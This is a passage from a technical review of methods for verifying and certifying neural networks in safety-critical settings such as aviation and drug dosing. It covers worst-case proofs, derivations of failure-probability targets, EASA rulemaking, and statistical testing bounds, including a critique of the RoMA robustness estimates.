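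Rounding is unlikely to matter for a property that holds with a comfortable margin, but it matters when the margin is thin or when someone builds a network to exploit it, as Szász and colleagues did. The developers of the verifier PyRAT say it remains sound under floating-point arithmetic when run on an ordinary processor. Programming errors are another risk. Eight of the competition's 13 verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

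For image networks, the most important limit is usually that a proof covers only the surroundings of one chosen image. To describe a whole network, researchers repeat the proof for many test images and report *certified accuracy*, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under every change up to r. Kaulen's narrow networks for photographs of ten kinds of object show what this looks like:

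| Perturbation size r | Correct on unaltered test images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Each row describes a separate network, trained for that row's r. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of a pixel's brightness range, so even the larger r is modest. Each proof is a worst-case result, but certified accuracy is a proportion of a sample, so it depends on the input distribution.

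### Two designs that keep the worst-case guarantee

When a system has few inputs, engineers can sometimes arrange the problem so that a proof covers all of its use. Two designs published in 2026 do this in different ways.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center study *Safety Nets* for collision avoidance. The original table of advice serves as the specification. They train a network to reproduce the table, run it on every entry, and store each wrong answer, with its correction, in a small second table. In use, the system checks the second table first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table on every entry, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a larger second table.

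In the best designs, the network got at least 97% of the entries right. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The method does not need branch and bound. Because the check runs the actual network, it also accounts for rounding, provided the aircraft's computer produces the same results.

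The guarantee applies only to the points in the table. A measured distance will usually fall between two of them, so the system must either round it to a listed value or rely on an answer that nobody has checked. An earlier version of Safety Nets avoided this gap by dividing a reduced problem into 304,000 boxes and using verifiers to check the network throughout each box. Both versions assume that the original table is correct. The tables in the 2026 work are also simplified. They fix the speeds of both aircraft in the horizontal case, and the full systems have up to 10,000 times as many situations to cover.

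The second design concerns vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) train a network to choose a dose every 12 hours based on the current concentration c and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They want to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit C, however long the treatment lasts. A verifier can't prove this alone, because the concentration follows exponential curves over time and the number of doses has no upper limit.

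Sirman and colleagues therefore divide the proof in two. In their model of the body, a single dose raises the concentration to a peak and then wears off, and the height of the peak is a constant K times the dose. If f(c) is the dose the network chooses, with the patient's other data fixed, it is enough to show that

∀c: 0 ≤ c ≤ C ⇒ c + K·f(c) ≤ C.

This is a linear condition on the network's input and output, so a verifier called Marabou can check it. If the limit is 20 units and the current concentration is 15, the condition allows only a dose that adds at most 5 units at its peak.

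The researchers prove the rest, an argument about time, in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. If the concentration is within the limit when the patient receives a dose, the condition keeps it there until the next dose, and the same reasoning applies to every later dose. The proof requires doses to be far enough apart for each to reach its peak. K depends on how quickly a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug, so the verifier needs values for each patient.

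The proof covers an unlimited number of doses, which no finite series of tests could do, but it holds for a model that treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. Sirman and colleagues chose that model partly because it is easier to verify, and they trained the network on synthetic data. If a real patient clears the drug more slowly than the model assumes, the concentration can exceed the limit even though the proof is correct. The property also covers only overdose, so a network that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it. Effective treatment needs a separate requirement.

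## How does a safety target for a whole system become a probability for its neural network?

A probabilistic requirement needs a value for ε, the largest failure probability allowed. In civil aviation, engineers first decide how often a harmful event may happen to the whole aircraft, then divide that allowance among the parts that could cause it. Setting ε to whatever a network already achieves would not make an aircraft safe enough. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, presents an initial method for extending the aviation procedure to a neural network that detects signs while an aircraft taxis.

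### A target set by severity

A safety assessment of the whole system sets a *quantitative safety objective*, which is the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event. In aviation, the event is a *failure condition*, such as the loss of a cockpit warning, and the limit is an average probability, usually per flight hour. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and judge the worst credible effect of each failure. Failures with more severe effects have lower limits.

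The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failure conditions by severity. The categories in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance for large aircraft, are no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and the depth of analysis depends on the category. A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins, causes passengers discomfort or adds a little to the crew's workload. Under FAA guidance for small aircraft, which Pai cites, a minor condition may have a probability of up to 0.001 per flight hour, or once in a thousand hours on average.

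Engineers then divide this allowance with a *fault tree*, a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine to cause the event. If the failure of either of two parts can cause the event alone, their failure probabilities roughly add, so each might be allowed 0.0005. If one part backs up the other and they fail independently, the probabilities multiply. Each could then fail with probability 0.03, since 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009.

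### Why software has no failure rate to meet

Engineers have traditionally given these numerical limits only to hardware. Sensors and circuits break at unpredictable times, but their makers can estimate how often. Software doesn't wear out. A programming error is present from the start and has the same effect whenever the input that triggers it occurs.

Aviation's software guidelines therefore deliberately omit failure probabilities, as Pai explains. They require developers to find and correct errors through reviews and tests, and the strictness of this process is called the *development assurance level*. A more serious failure condition requires a lower failure probability for the hardware and a stricter process for the software.

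Like software, a trained network gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same image. But developers can't expect to find and correct all its errors, because training on examples usually leaves some wrong answers on images nobody has tried. Pai therefore gives the network both a development assurance level and a numerical limit, and expects regulators to require both. The numerical limit is meaningful because the images arrive at random.

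This reasoning would also give a failure probability to an ordinary program with a bug, since its inputs vary too. The better reason for treating networks differently is that engineers fix a bug when they find it, but they accept a network knowing that it will make some errors, so they have to limit how many. Fault trees conventionally include only hardware failures. Pai adds the network's insufficient performance as another possible cause and acknowledges that this is unconventional.

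### From a flight hour to a sign

Pai adapts the example from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A neural network detects No Entry signs, which mark restricted areas of an airport, in images from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out. The pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. A malfunction of the alert therefore counts as minor and is allowed a probability of up to 0.001 per flight hour. If the pilots relied on the system to stop the aircraft, a missed sign could be more serious and the limit could be lower.

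The fault tree allows a probability of 0.0004 per flight for the network's missed signs. Pai does not show how this per-flight figure follows from the hourly one. Over the assumed average flight of four hours, 0.001 per hour comes to about 0.004 per flight. The network's share would then be one tenth, which would be a reasonable division, with the rest left for the controller, the cockpit warning system and other hardware.

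Pai then halves 0.0004 to 0.0002, citing an average of two No Entry signs per flight and an average flight of four hours. Only the number of signs explains the halving. If the network misses each sign with probability 0.0002, the probability of a miss on a flight with two signs is about 0.0004, so the new figure is most naturally read as a limit per sign. Pai labels it "per flight" in some places, which would leave the halving unexplained, and "per taxi operation" in others, which works if the aircraft passes one sign on its way to the runway and another after landing.

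The result also depends on the airports the aircraft uses. At airports with four signs per flight instead of two, the same safety target would allow a miss probability of only 0.0001 per sign.

### From a sign to a single image

The system has 12 images in which to find each sign, a number based on figures Pai lists. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots travels 15.4 metres per second. The pilot may take 3 seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 metres, and braking takes another 20. The system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. To capture 12 images in that time, the camera must take about ten per second.

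A simple rule turns the 12 answers into one decision: the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If m is the probability of a miss on one image, and the images fail independently, then

Pr(missed sign) = Σ from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Pai finds that this reaches the limit of 0.0002 at m ≈ 0.124, and sets the requirement at m ≤ 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that misses one sign image in ten can thus satisfy a limit of one missed sign in 5,000, if the assumption of independence holds.

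| Miss probability per image (m) | Missed signs if images fail independently | Missed signs if all 12 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.10 |
| 0.12 | 0.00016 | 0.12 |
| 0.124 | 0.0002 | 0.124 |
| 0.20 | 0.0039 | 0.20 |

The limit on m also depends on how many detections the system requires, here 6. According to Pai's graph, m could be as high as about 0.18 if the system required 5 detections, but only about 0.09 if it required 7. A lower threshold allows a weaker network but makes it easier for a few mistaken detections to trigger a false alert. Pai's calculation doesn't include this risk because he considers only taxiing with a sign present, and he admits that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

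Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of 5 and allowed m to reach 0.19, using an approximation that Pai considers poorly justified. With those values, the exact formula gives a 0.0004 probability of missing a sign, twice the limit.

Pai also limits the share of misses in each set of 12 images to 0.187, which permits two misses but not three. This limit doesn't fit well with the others. A network that misses each image independently with probability m = 0.1 would exceed it in about 11% of sets, although the system still confirms a sign after as many as six misses.

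### Images that fail together

The formula assumes that the network fails on each of the 12 images independently, but the images show the same sign from the same camera within about a second, so glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network fails on all 12 images or on none. The probability of missing a sign is then m, and a network that meets the requirement of 0.1 can exceed the limit of 0.0002 by a factor of 500.

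Much weaker dependence can still make the system miss its target. Suppose 1% of approaches face a low sun and the network misses the sign in 60% of those images, while on other approaches it misses the sign in about 9.5%. The average miss rate is still 0.1, so the network meets the per-image requirement. But on the low-sun approaches, it fails on 7 or more of the 12 images about two thirds of the time. Overall, the system misses about 0.0067 of signs, more than 30 times the limit.

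Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but says he uses the formula only to set requirements, not to check them. Engineers must test the finished system on realistic, correlated sequences and check, among other requirements, that it misses fewer than 0.02% of signs. He also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction" because random failures lie between perfect performance and the worst case, in which the network fails on every image.

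Only the first part of this defence is sound. The construction assumes independence, and without it a network can satisfy m ≤ 0.1 and still miss far too many signs. Real networks may fail in clusters, so it is no reassurance that the worst case is even worse than random failure. The per-image limit isn't strictly necessary either. A network that always missed the sign in the first five images, when it is furthest away, and always detected it in the other seven would detect every sign despite a per-image miss rate of 42%.

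The per-image figure is therefore a useful goal for training the network, but the safety case depends on the requirement for whole sequences. Measuring a rate of 0.0002 over separate approaches takes much more testing than measuring a rate of 0.1 over images.

Pai's derivation also assumes that the camera works, that no other object looks like a No Entry sign and that nothing corrupts the images on their way to the network. The system has no backup, which Pai regards as conservative because redundancy would allow each part a higher failure probability. He also wants failures of local robustness, which are errors caused by small perturbations, to count towards the same limit as other errors, but he leaves the method for future work.

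### From test images to all images

The limit on m concerns all the images of signs that the network will receive in use, but testers see only a sample. A *generalisation bound* limits how far the failure rate over all inputs is likely to differ from the rate on a sample. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, made such bounds central to two joint projects on neural networks.

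*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the development process that came from the first project. Traditional aircraft development follows a V, from requirements down to the design and back up through tests. The new process adds steps for preparing data, training the network and checking what it has learned, which turn the V into a W. Developers test the trained network on data kept out of training, then pass the resulting performance guarantee and the known failures to the safety assessment.

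Pai shows what such a guarantee costs in the braking example. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples. To keep the measured rate within t of the true rate, except with probability α, the number of test images n must satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2t²).

Here α covers errors in both directions, so it also limits the chance of wrongly passing the network. Pai sets α = 0.001 and t = 0.012, which is half the gap between the required test result of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. These values give 26,393 images. Halving t would quadruple that number.

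Pai calls this figure pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution and so must cover the most variable case, a failure rate of 50%. With the usual normal approximation and a rate of 0.124, about 8,200 images would be enough. Either way, the images must be independent. Taking 12 images on each of 2,200 approaches would produce 26,400 images, but far fewer independent ones.

The formula applies to a single network chosen before anyone looks at the test results. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several networks on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee, because the best score may be due to luck. The standard correction, the union bound, multiplies α by the number of candidates. Choosing among 100 networks raises the number of images required from 26,393 to about 42,400, which is still manageable.

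The guarantee is much harder to obtain from training data than from separate test data. Pai suggests that the same calculation could determine the size of the training set, but training selects the network to fit those images, so a simple union bound has to cover every network that training could have produced. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and the formula then requires about 77 billion images. With 26,393 images, it would guarantee only that the true failure rate is within about 20 of the measured one, which is useless because a rate can't exceed 1. More refined bounds exist.

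Even a tight bound applies only to images from the same distribution as the test set. Cima and colleagues therefore consider it essential to ensure that inputs in use fit the distribution identified during development, and they discuss monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs during flight. They also require developers to check that the network's performance is maintained when it is moved to the aircraft's computer, although their report is explicitly not binding guidance.

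### European rules and the joint standard

EASA has continued to work on the problem. EASA (2024) lists generalisation guarantees among the main topics of MLEAP, a research project whose findings feed into both EASA's rules and the industry standard. But according to Pai, the second issue of EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in 2024, proposes relating safety objectives to a network's performance but doesn't explain how to derive one from the other. Pai tries to show how in his braking example.

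The gap could affect future law, because EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* make this guidance the basis for the new rules. The European Union's AI Act applies to civil aviation only to a limited extent and relies instead on the sector's own legislation (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), so EASA has to write the detailed requirements.

EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work together with them. The braking alert would probably belong to Level 1. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the framework initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be. The framework also excludes safety-related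 systems that continue to learn in use. This makes the numerical target easier to test, because a network whose weights kept changing would have no fixed failure probability.

The proposal has not yet become a rule. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal would adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA issued a new version of its guidance that also covers advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

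The joint industry standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, is also unfinished. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a committee in 2019 to write it. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI built into aircraft and ground equipment. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft during August and September 2025.

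The publication date has moved repeatedly. An earlier EUROCAE page gave the end of 2025, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 in August 2025, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. In a video that EUROCAE (2025) announced, two committee members, from Boeing and Collins Aerospace, discussed how the draft connects to the existing safety assessment procedure and uses formal methods. Pai says parts of his work have informed the committee. The committee's reports with supporting information and worked use cases are due by the end of June 2027.

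## How is a failure probability shown by testing, and how small can it be?

In Pai's taxiing example, the finished system must miss no more than one sign in 5,000. Engineers can test this by running the system on many approaches and counting the misses. The smallest failure probability they can claim depends on the number of approaches they test and the number of signs the system misses.

### Counting failures

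Suppose a network's failure probability p is exactly ε, the largest value allowed. It passes one test with probability 1 − ε and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A network with a higher p is even less likely to get through. So if

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ α,

then n tests without a failure show that p is at most ε with confidence 1 − α. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε), which for small ε is very close to ln(1/α) / ε. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, so engineers need about 3/ε tests. The sign system would need 15,000 separate approaches without a miss. The 12 images from one approach count as a single test because they tend to fail together.

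For ε = 0.0001, the formula gives about 30,000 tests. A plan can also allow one failure. At p = ε, the probability of at most one failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ + nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% at about 47,000 tests. Engineers have to choose the plan before they start. If they repeat the 30,000-test run with new inputs every time the network fails, a network with p = ε has a 5% chance of passing each run and a better than even chance of passing within 14 runs.

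The zero-failure test also often rejects networks that meet the limit. A network whose p is half the limit passes 30,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. One whose p is a tenth of the limit still fails at least once in about a quarter of such runs.

These are exact binomial bounds, which means they use the exact probability of each number of failures. Pai's calculation for single images used Hoeffding's inequality instead. In its one-sided form, it requires

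n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²)

tests to ensure that the true failure rate exceeds the measured one by more than t with probability at most α. For rare failures this is far more expensive, as the approximate figures for 95% confidence show.

| Largest failure probability allowed (ε) | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Hoeffding, with t = ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 470 | 15,000 |
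| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 150 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests here because, as Pai notes, it has to cover a failure rate of 50%. A single pass-or-fail test with failure rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at p = 0.0001. This difference accounts for a factor of 2,500 in the number of tests, and slack in the inequality accounts for the remaining factor of two. After 30,000 tests without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality shows only that p is at most 0.7%, although the same tests support a limit of 0.01%.

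The number of samples needed depends heavily on the formula. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues offer two methods for their target-region example, where the probability and the confidence are both 0.999. One uses a Hoeffding-type inequality and needs 3,800,452 samples. The other checks whether the worst output in the sample still lies in the region, and needs 12,510. The zero-failure formula needs 6,905 for the same probability and confidence.

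Levy and Perl, who propose statistical certificates for regulators, say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples are needed to show a failure probability of at most one in a billion with 99% confidence. They don't give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million tests per second, that would take more than 70,000 years. The zero-failure test would need 4.6 billion samples, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed.

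### The limit on testing

Aviation sets a limit of one in a billion per hour on the probability of failure in its most critical functions, such as flight control. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no realistic amount of testing could demonstrate that a system meets this limit. The test would need three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running day and night, it would take 342 years. They also considered systems that combine several separately written programs, so that one can correct another. If the programs fail independently, the calculated failure probability is tiny, but engineers can't confirm independence at that level without the same unrealistic amount of testing.

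Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a rational observer should believe after a successful test. If the observer starts with no useful information and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only about 50%. A year of operation without failure is therefore very little evidence of how the system would perform over the next hundred thousand years.

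A neural network can process test inputs much faster than an aircraft can accumulate flight hours. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* reports that large image classifiers took about 0.003 seconds per input. At that speed, one graphics processor can run 30,000 tests in 90 seconds and 3 billion in about 104 days. It is therefore feasible to test for a failure probability as small as one in a billion when the inputs are random perturbations of a stored image, because the correct answer is already known.

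For most requirements, however, the supply of inputs limits how many tests engineers can run. Each test of the sign system needs a new approach, in its own weather and light, and someone has to establish where the sign was. A simulator can produce as many approaches as engineers want, but the result then applies only to simulated approaches. Counting images instead of hours doesn't help. A camera that takes ten images per second produces 36,000 an hour, so if any wrong answer could cause the accident, the limit on failure probability per image has to be about 36,000 times lower than the limit per hour.

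The target for road traffic is less extreme. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), uses the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the 3/ε rule with each mile counted as a test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

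That distance is now within reach. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. If nobody had died in a crash during those miles, they would show a rate of at most 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human average. But human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, so a car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation also treats all the miles as tests of one system, but companies keep changing the software.

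### Ways to need fewer tests

Engineers can reduce the number of tests by planning them better or adding an assumption. In *sequential* testing, they check the results as they come in and stop early once the answer is clear. This requires no assumption about the network beyond independent tests, but they must set the stopping rule before testing starts.

PROVERO, the tool presented in *Scalable Quantitative Verification*, tests whether the failure probability p is at most a limit ε or greater than ε + t. It starts with easier tests, such as whether p is far above ε, and moves closer to ε only if those are inconclusive. Each test uses part of the allowed error α, so the total error stays within α. In one example with a limit of 0.1, a tolerance t of 0.001 and a true p of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples to reject the network at 99% confidence. A direct estimate accurate enough for the same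 tolerance needs 55 million.

The largest reported saving in samples, a factor of 687, is relative to a formula that, like Hoeffding's, ignores how rare the failures are. Most of the saving comes from avoiding that formula, and exact binomial bounds avoid it too. The tests were of small digit classifiers, with ε = 0.0001, t = 0.001 and 99% confidence, and took 80,424 samples on average. Because of the tolerance t, a "yes" shows only that p is at most 0.0011, 11 times the nominal limit ε. An ordinary test with a fixed sample of about 10,600 inputs, which passes a network with up to four failures, would distinguish p = 0.0001 from p = 0.0011 with the same confidence.

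*Conformal* methods also rest on counting. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for the verification tool NNV, describes how they work. The tool runs the network on random inputs, scores each output by its distance from a central value, and sorts the scores. It picks one of the highest scores as a limit and draws a box around all outputs that score no higher. If every output in the box is acceptable, then so is nearly every output of the network.

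In the documentation's example, the tool draws 100,000 inputs and takes the second-highest score as the limit. This gives 0.9995 confidence that a new output will stay within the limit with probability above 0.9999. One score lies above the limit, so the result is equivalent to 100,000 tests with one failure, for which the binomial formula gives the same confidence. The conformal method lets engineers set the limit after seeing the outputs, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests.

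A simpler conformal guarantee needs only 9,999 inputs for a probability of 0.9999, but that probability is an average over all the samples the tool might have drawn. For a particular sample, the confidence that its limit holds with probability at least 0.9999 is only about 63%. VeriVITAL therefore uses the stricter version, which includes both the probability and the confidence.

NNV uses the method for networks that label every pixel of an image, whose output can contain more than two million numbers. A simple box around so many numbers is too loose to be useful. The tool therefore trains a small network to approximate the large one, calculates the small network's possible outputs for all allowed inputs, and uses the conformal method only to bound the difference between the two. It must repeat the sampling for each image it checks.

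*Importance sampling* can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Testers draw more inputs from regions where they expect failures, then give each failure a lower weight to correct for the oversampling. The toy network fails when two numbers between 0 and 1 are both below 0.001, so p is one in a million. If testers draw 10,000 inputs from the whole square, they have only a 1% chance of seeing any failure. If they instead draw all 10,000 from the corner where both numbers are below 0.01, about 100, or 1%, will fail. That corner covers 0.0001 of the square, so the estimate of p is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million.

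The estimate is right only if there are no failures outside the corner. To look for failures elsewhere, testers could draw half of the inputs from the whole square. An input from the corner then has a weight of about 0.0002, and an input from elsewhere has a weight of 2. A single failure outside the corner would add 0.0002 to the estimate, which is 200 times its previous value. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) criticises importance sampling because a few samples with large weights can ruin the estimate.

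*Splitting*, the method Webb and colleagues used, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. In the toy network, the larger of the two numbers measures how close an input is to failing. Testers draw 1,000 inputs, keep the 100 closest to failure, make small random changes to those to create new inputs, and repeat. Each stage keeps about a tenth of the inputs, and they reach the failing corner after six stages, so the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method assumes that the measure can identify inputs near a failure and that the random changes can reach every failing region. If a second failing region lay elsewhere in the square and the measure didn't identify the inputs around it as close to failing, the selected inputs would move away from it. *Scalable Quantitative Verification* also points out that the method of Webb and colleagues, unlike PROVERO, doesn't let the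 user set a confidence level.

Engineers may have evidence from before the test, such as the record of an earlier version of the network. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the failure probability p, which is hard to justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief about p and uses the least favourable distribution that fits it.

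Suppose engineers are 90% sure that p is at most 0.00001 and want to be 95% sure that it is at most 0.0001. The least favourable distribution places the 90% at exactly 0.00001 and the other 10% just above 0.0001, where an unacceptable network has the best chance of passing. After n tests without a failure, the remaining doubt is

0.1(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ].

The doubt falls to 5% after about 8,300 tests, compared with 30,000 without the prior belief. The corresponding 95% is a degree of belief about this network, which is different from the confidence level 1 − α. If the engineers had started only 50% sure, they would need about 33,000 tests, which is more than they would need without the prior belief.

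For conventional software, engineers sometimes argue that a program may contain no errors, which lets them assign some probability to p = 0. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) think this argument is unlikely to work for neural networks, because people find failures in them too easily. Prior evidence also helps little with the most demanding targets. Even engineers who were 90% sure that p was at most one in ten billion would need about 830 million tests to be 95% sure that it was at most one in a billion.

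### Fitting a curve to the tail

Testers can also estimate how often rare failures occur by measuring how close ordinary inputs come to failing and extrapolating. Levy and Katz do this with RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which estimates how often random perturbations of one image make a network fail.

RoMA creates perturbed copies of the image, typically 1,000, each changed by at most r. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest score given to any wrong answer. A failure is a score above a chosen threshold, such as 60%. Levy and Katz ignore wrong answers with lower scores because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low.

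RoMA then checks whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, using the Anderson-Darling test, which gives particular weight to the highest and lowest values. If the scores don't fit, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score s with (s^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln s if λ = 0. Software chooses λ to make the result as close to normal as possible. If the scores still don't fit, RoMA reports failure. Otherwise it calculates their mean and standard deviation and uses the normal curve to calculate the probability of exceeding the threshold.

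In one example, the scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 lies about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so a normal curve gives a failure probability of about 4%. Testers could estimate a rate that high by counting failures. The curve is more useful in a second example, where the transformed threshold lies 3.71 standard deviations above the mean. There it gives a failure probability of about 0.0001, although Levy and Katz report 0.0002. A tester would expect only one or two failures among the 10,000 perturbed images in that example.

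An estimate of this kind depends on the shape of the curve in a region with almost no data. Suppose that 99.9% of perturbations give normally distributed scores well below the threshold, and the other 0.1% fall in a small region where the network always fails. A sample of 1,000 misses this region 37% of the time. The scores then look normal, and RoMA could report a failure probability of one in a million when the true value is at least one in a thousand. The zero-failure bound from the same sample is much weaker, with p at most 0.003, but it still holds. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow region of failures and lead RoMA to certify an unsafe system.

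Levy and Katz say that the Anderson-Darling test guarantees sound results. This claim is too strong, because the test can only show that the sampled scores are compatible with a normal distribution, and they may also be compatible with many others.

Without the transformation, the scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images of ten kinds of object. With it, RoMA produced a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. It failed more often when r was very small or very large. Levy and Katz suggest using a larger sample or different images when the method fails. But if testers replace the images on which RoMA fails, the results describe only images on which it works.

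*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA from one image to a category, such as all images of ships. It runs RoMA on 100 images from the category and averages the results. For a network that classifies ten kinds of object, the average robustness was between 99.52% and 99.91%, depending on the category. But the stated margin of error is 5 percentage points, so even the best category could have a failure probability of about 5%.

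The margin is also doubtful. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that the averaged values can't exceed, here 0 and 1. Levy and colleagues instead used a range of five standard deviations on either side, calculated from the observed values. This let them report a chance of at most 0.16% that the error was larger than the margin. With the limits 0 and 1, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of overestimating robustness by more than 5 points is at most 61%. gRoMA also skips images that the network gets wrong before any perturbation. The network's test accuracy was 93.7%, so these errors are much more common than the failures gRoMA measures.

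*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) applied RoMA to two versions of a language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. When words were replaced with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When typing errors were introduced, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. The estimated robustness was still within 0.17 percentage points of the value found by trying every possible single-letter change. But the paper appears to have calculated robustness as the share of altered sentences that the model still classified correctly. If so, the close match is evidence that ordinary sampling is accurate, not that the fitted curve is.

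They also compared RoMA with an exact method that divides the input space into pieces and calculates the share of the space where the network fails. The exact method finished on six small artificial networks.

| Exact failure probability | RoMA's estimate | Time for exact count | Time for RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
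| 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 minutes | 7 minutes |

Levy and colleagues report a margin of error of no more than 1%, which the table shows is an absolute difference of up to 1 percentage point. In relative terms, RoMA underestimated the first network's failure probability by 9%. An error of 1 percentage point is 100 times a target of 0.0001 (0.01 percentage points). A method that always gave an estimate of zero would also be within 1 point for any network with a failure probability of 1% or less.

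Levy and Perl combine results from two different parts of the experiment when they write that RoMA came within 1% of the exact values in under 16 minutes. The time comes from five of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where RoMA took between 10 and 15 minutes and estimated failure probabilities between 0.8% and 2.8%. The exact method had not finished on these networks after 24 hours, so nobody knows how accurate those estimates are.

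Failures are common enough in all six networks to measure by counting them in a random sample, so none of the networks tests the extrapolation that RoMA was designed for. The failure rate in a sample of 10,000 inputs is usually within 1 percentage point of the true rate. A more relevant comparison would use networks whose failure probability is close to 0.0001, and it wouldn't require exact counting. Ten million random perturbations of one image would produce about 1,000 failures, enough to measure the probability to within roughly 6% of its true value at 95% confidence. At 0.003 seconds each, they would take a little over eight hours.

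## Can a failure probability be proved from the network's weights?

Testing for rare failures takes a very large number of inputs, and every test has some chance α of passing a bad network. Engineers who have the network's weights and a formula for the input distribution can avoid both problems by proving a bound on the failure probability p. The usual method is branch and bound, which verifiers also use for worst-case properties. Here the verifier continues past the first violation and measures the total probability of the inputs that fail.

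### Adding up the pieces

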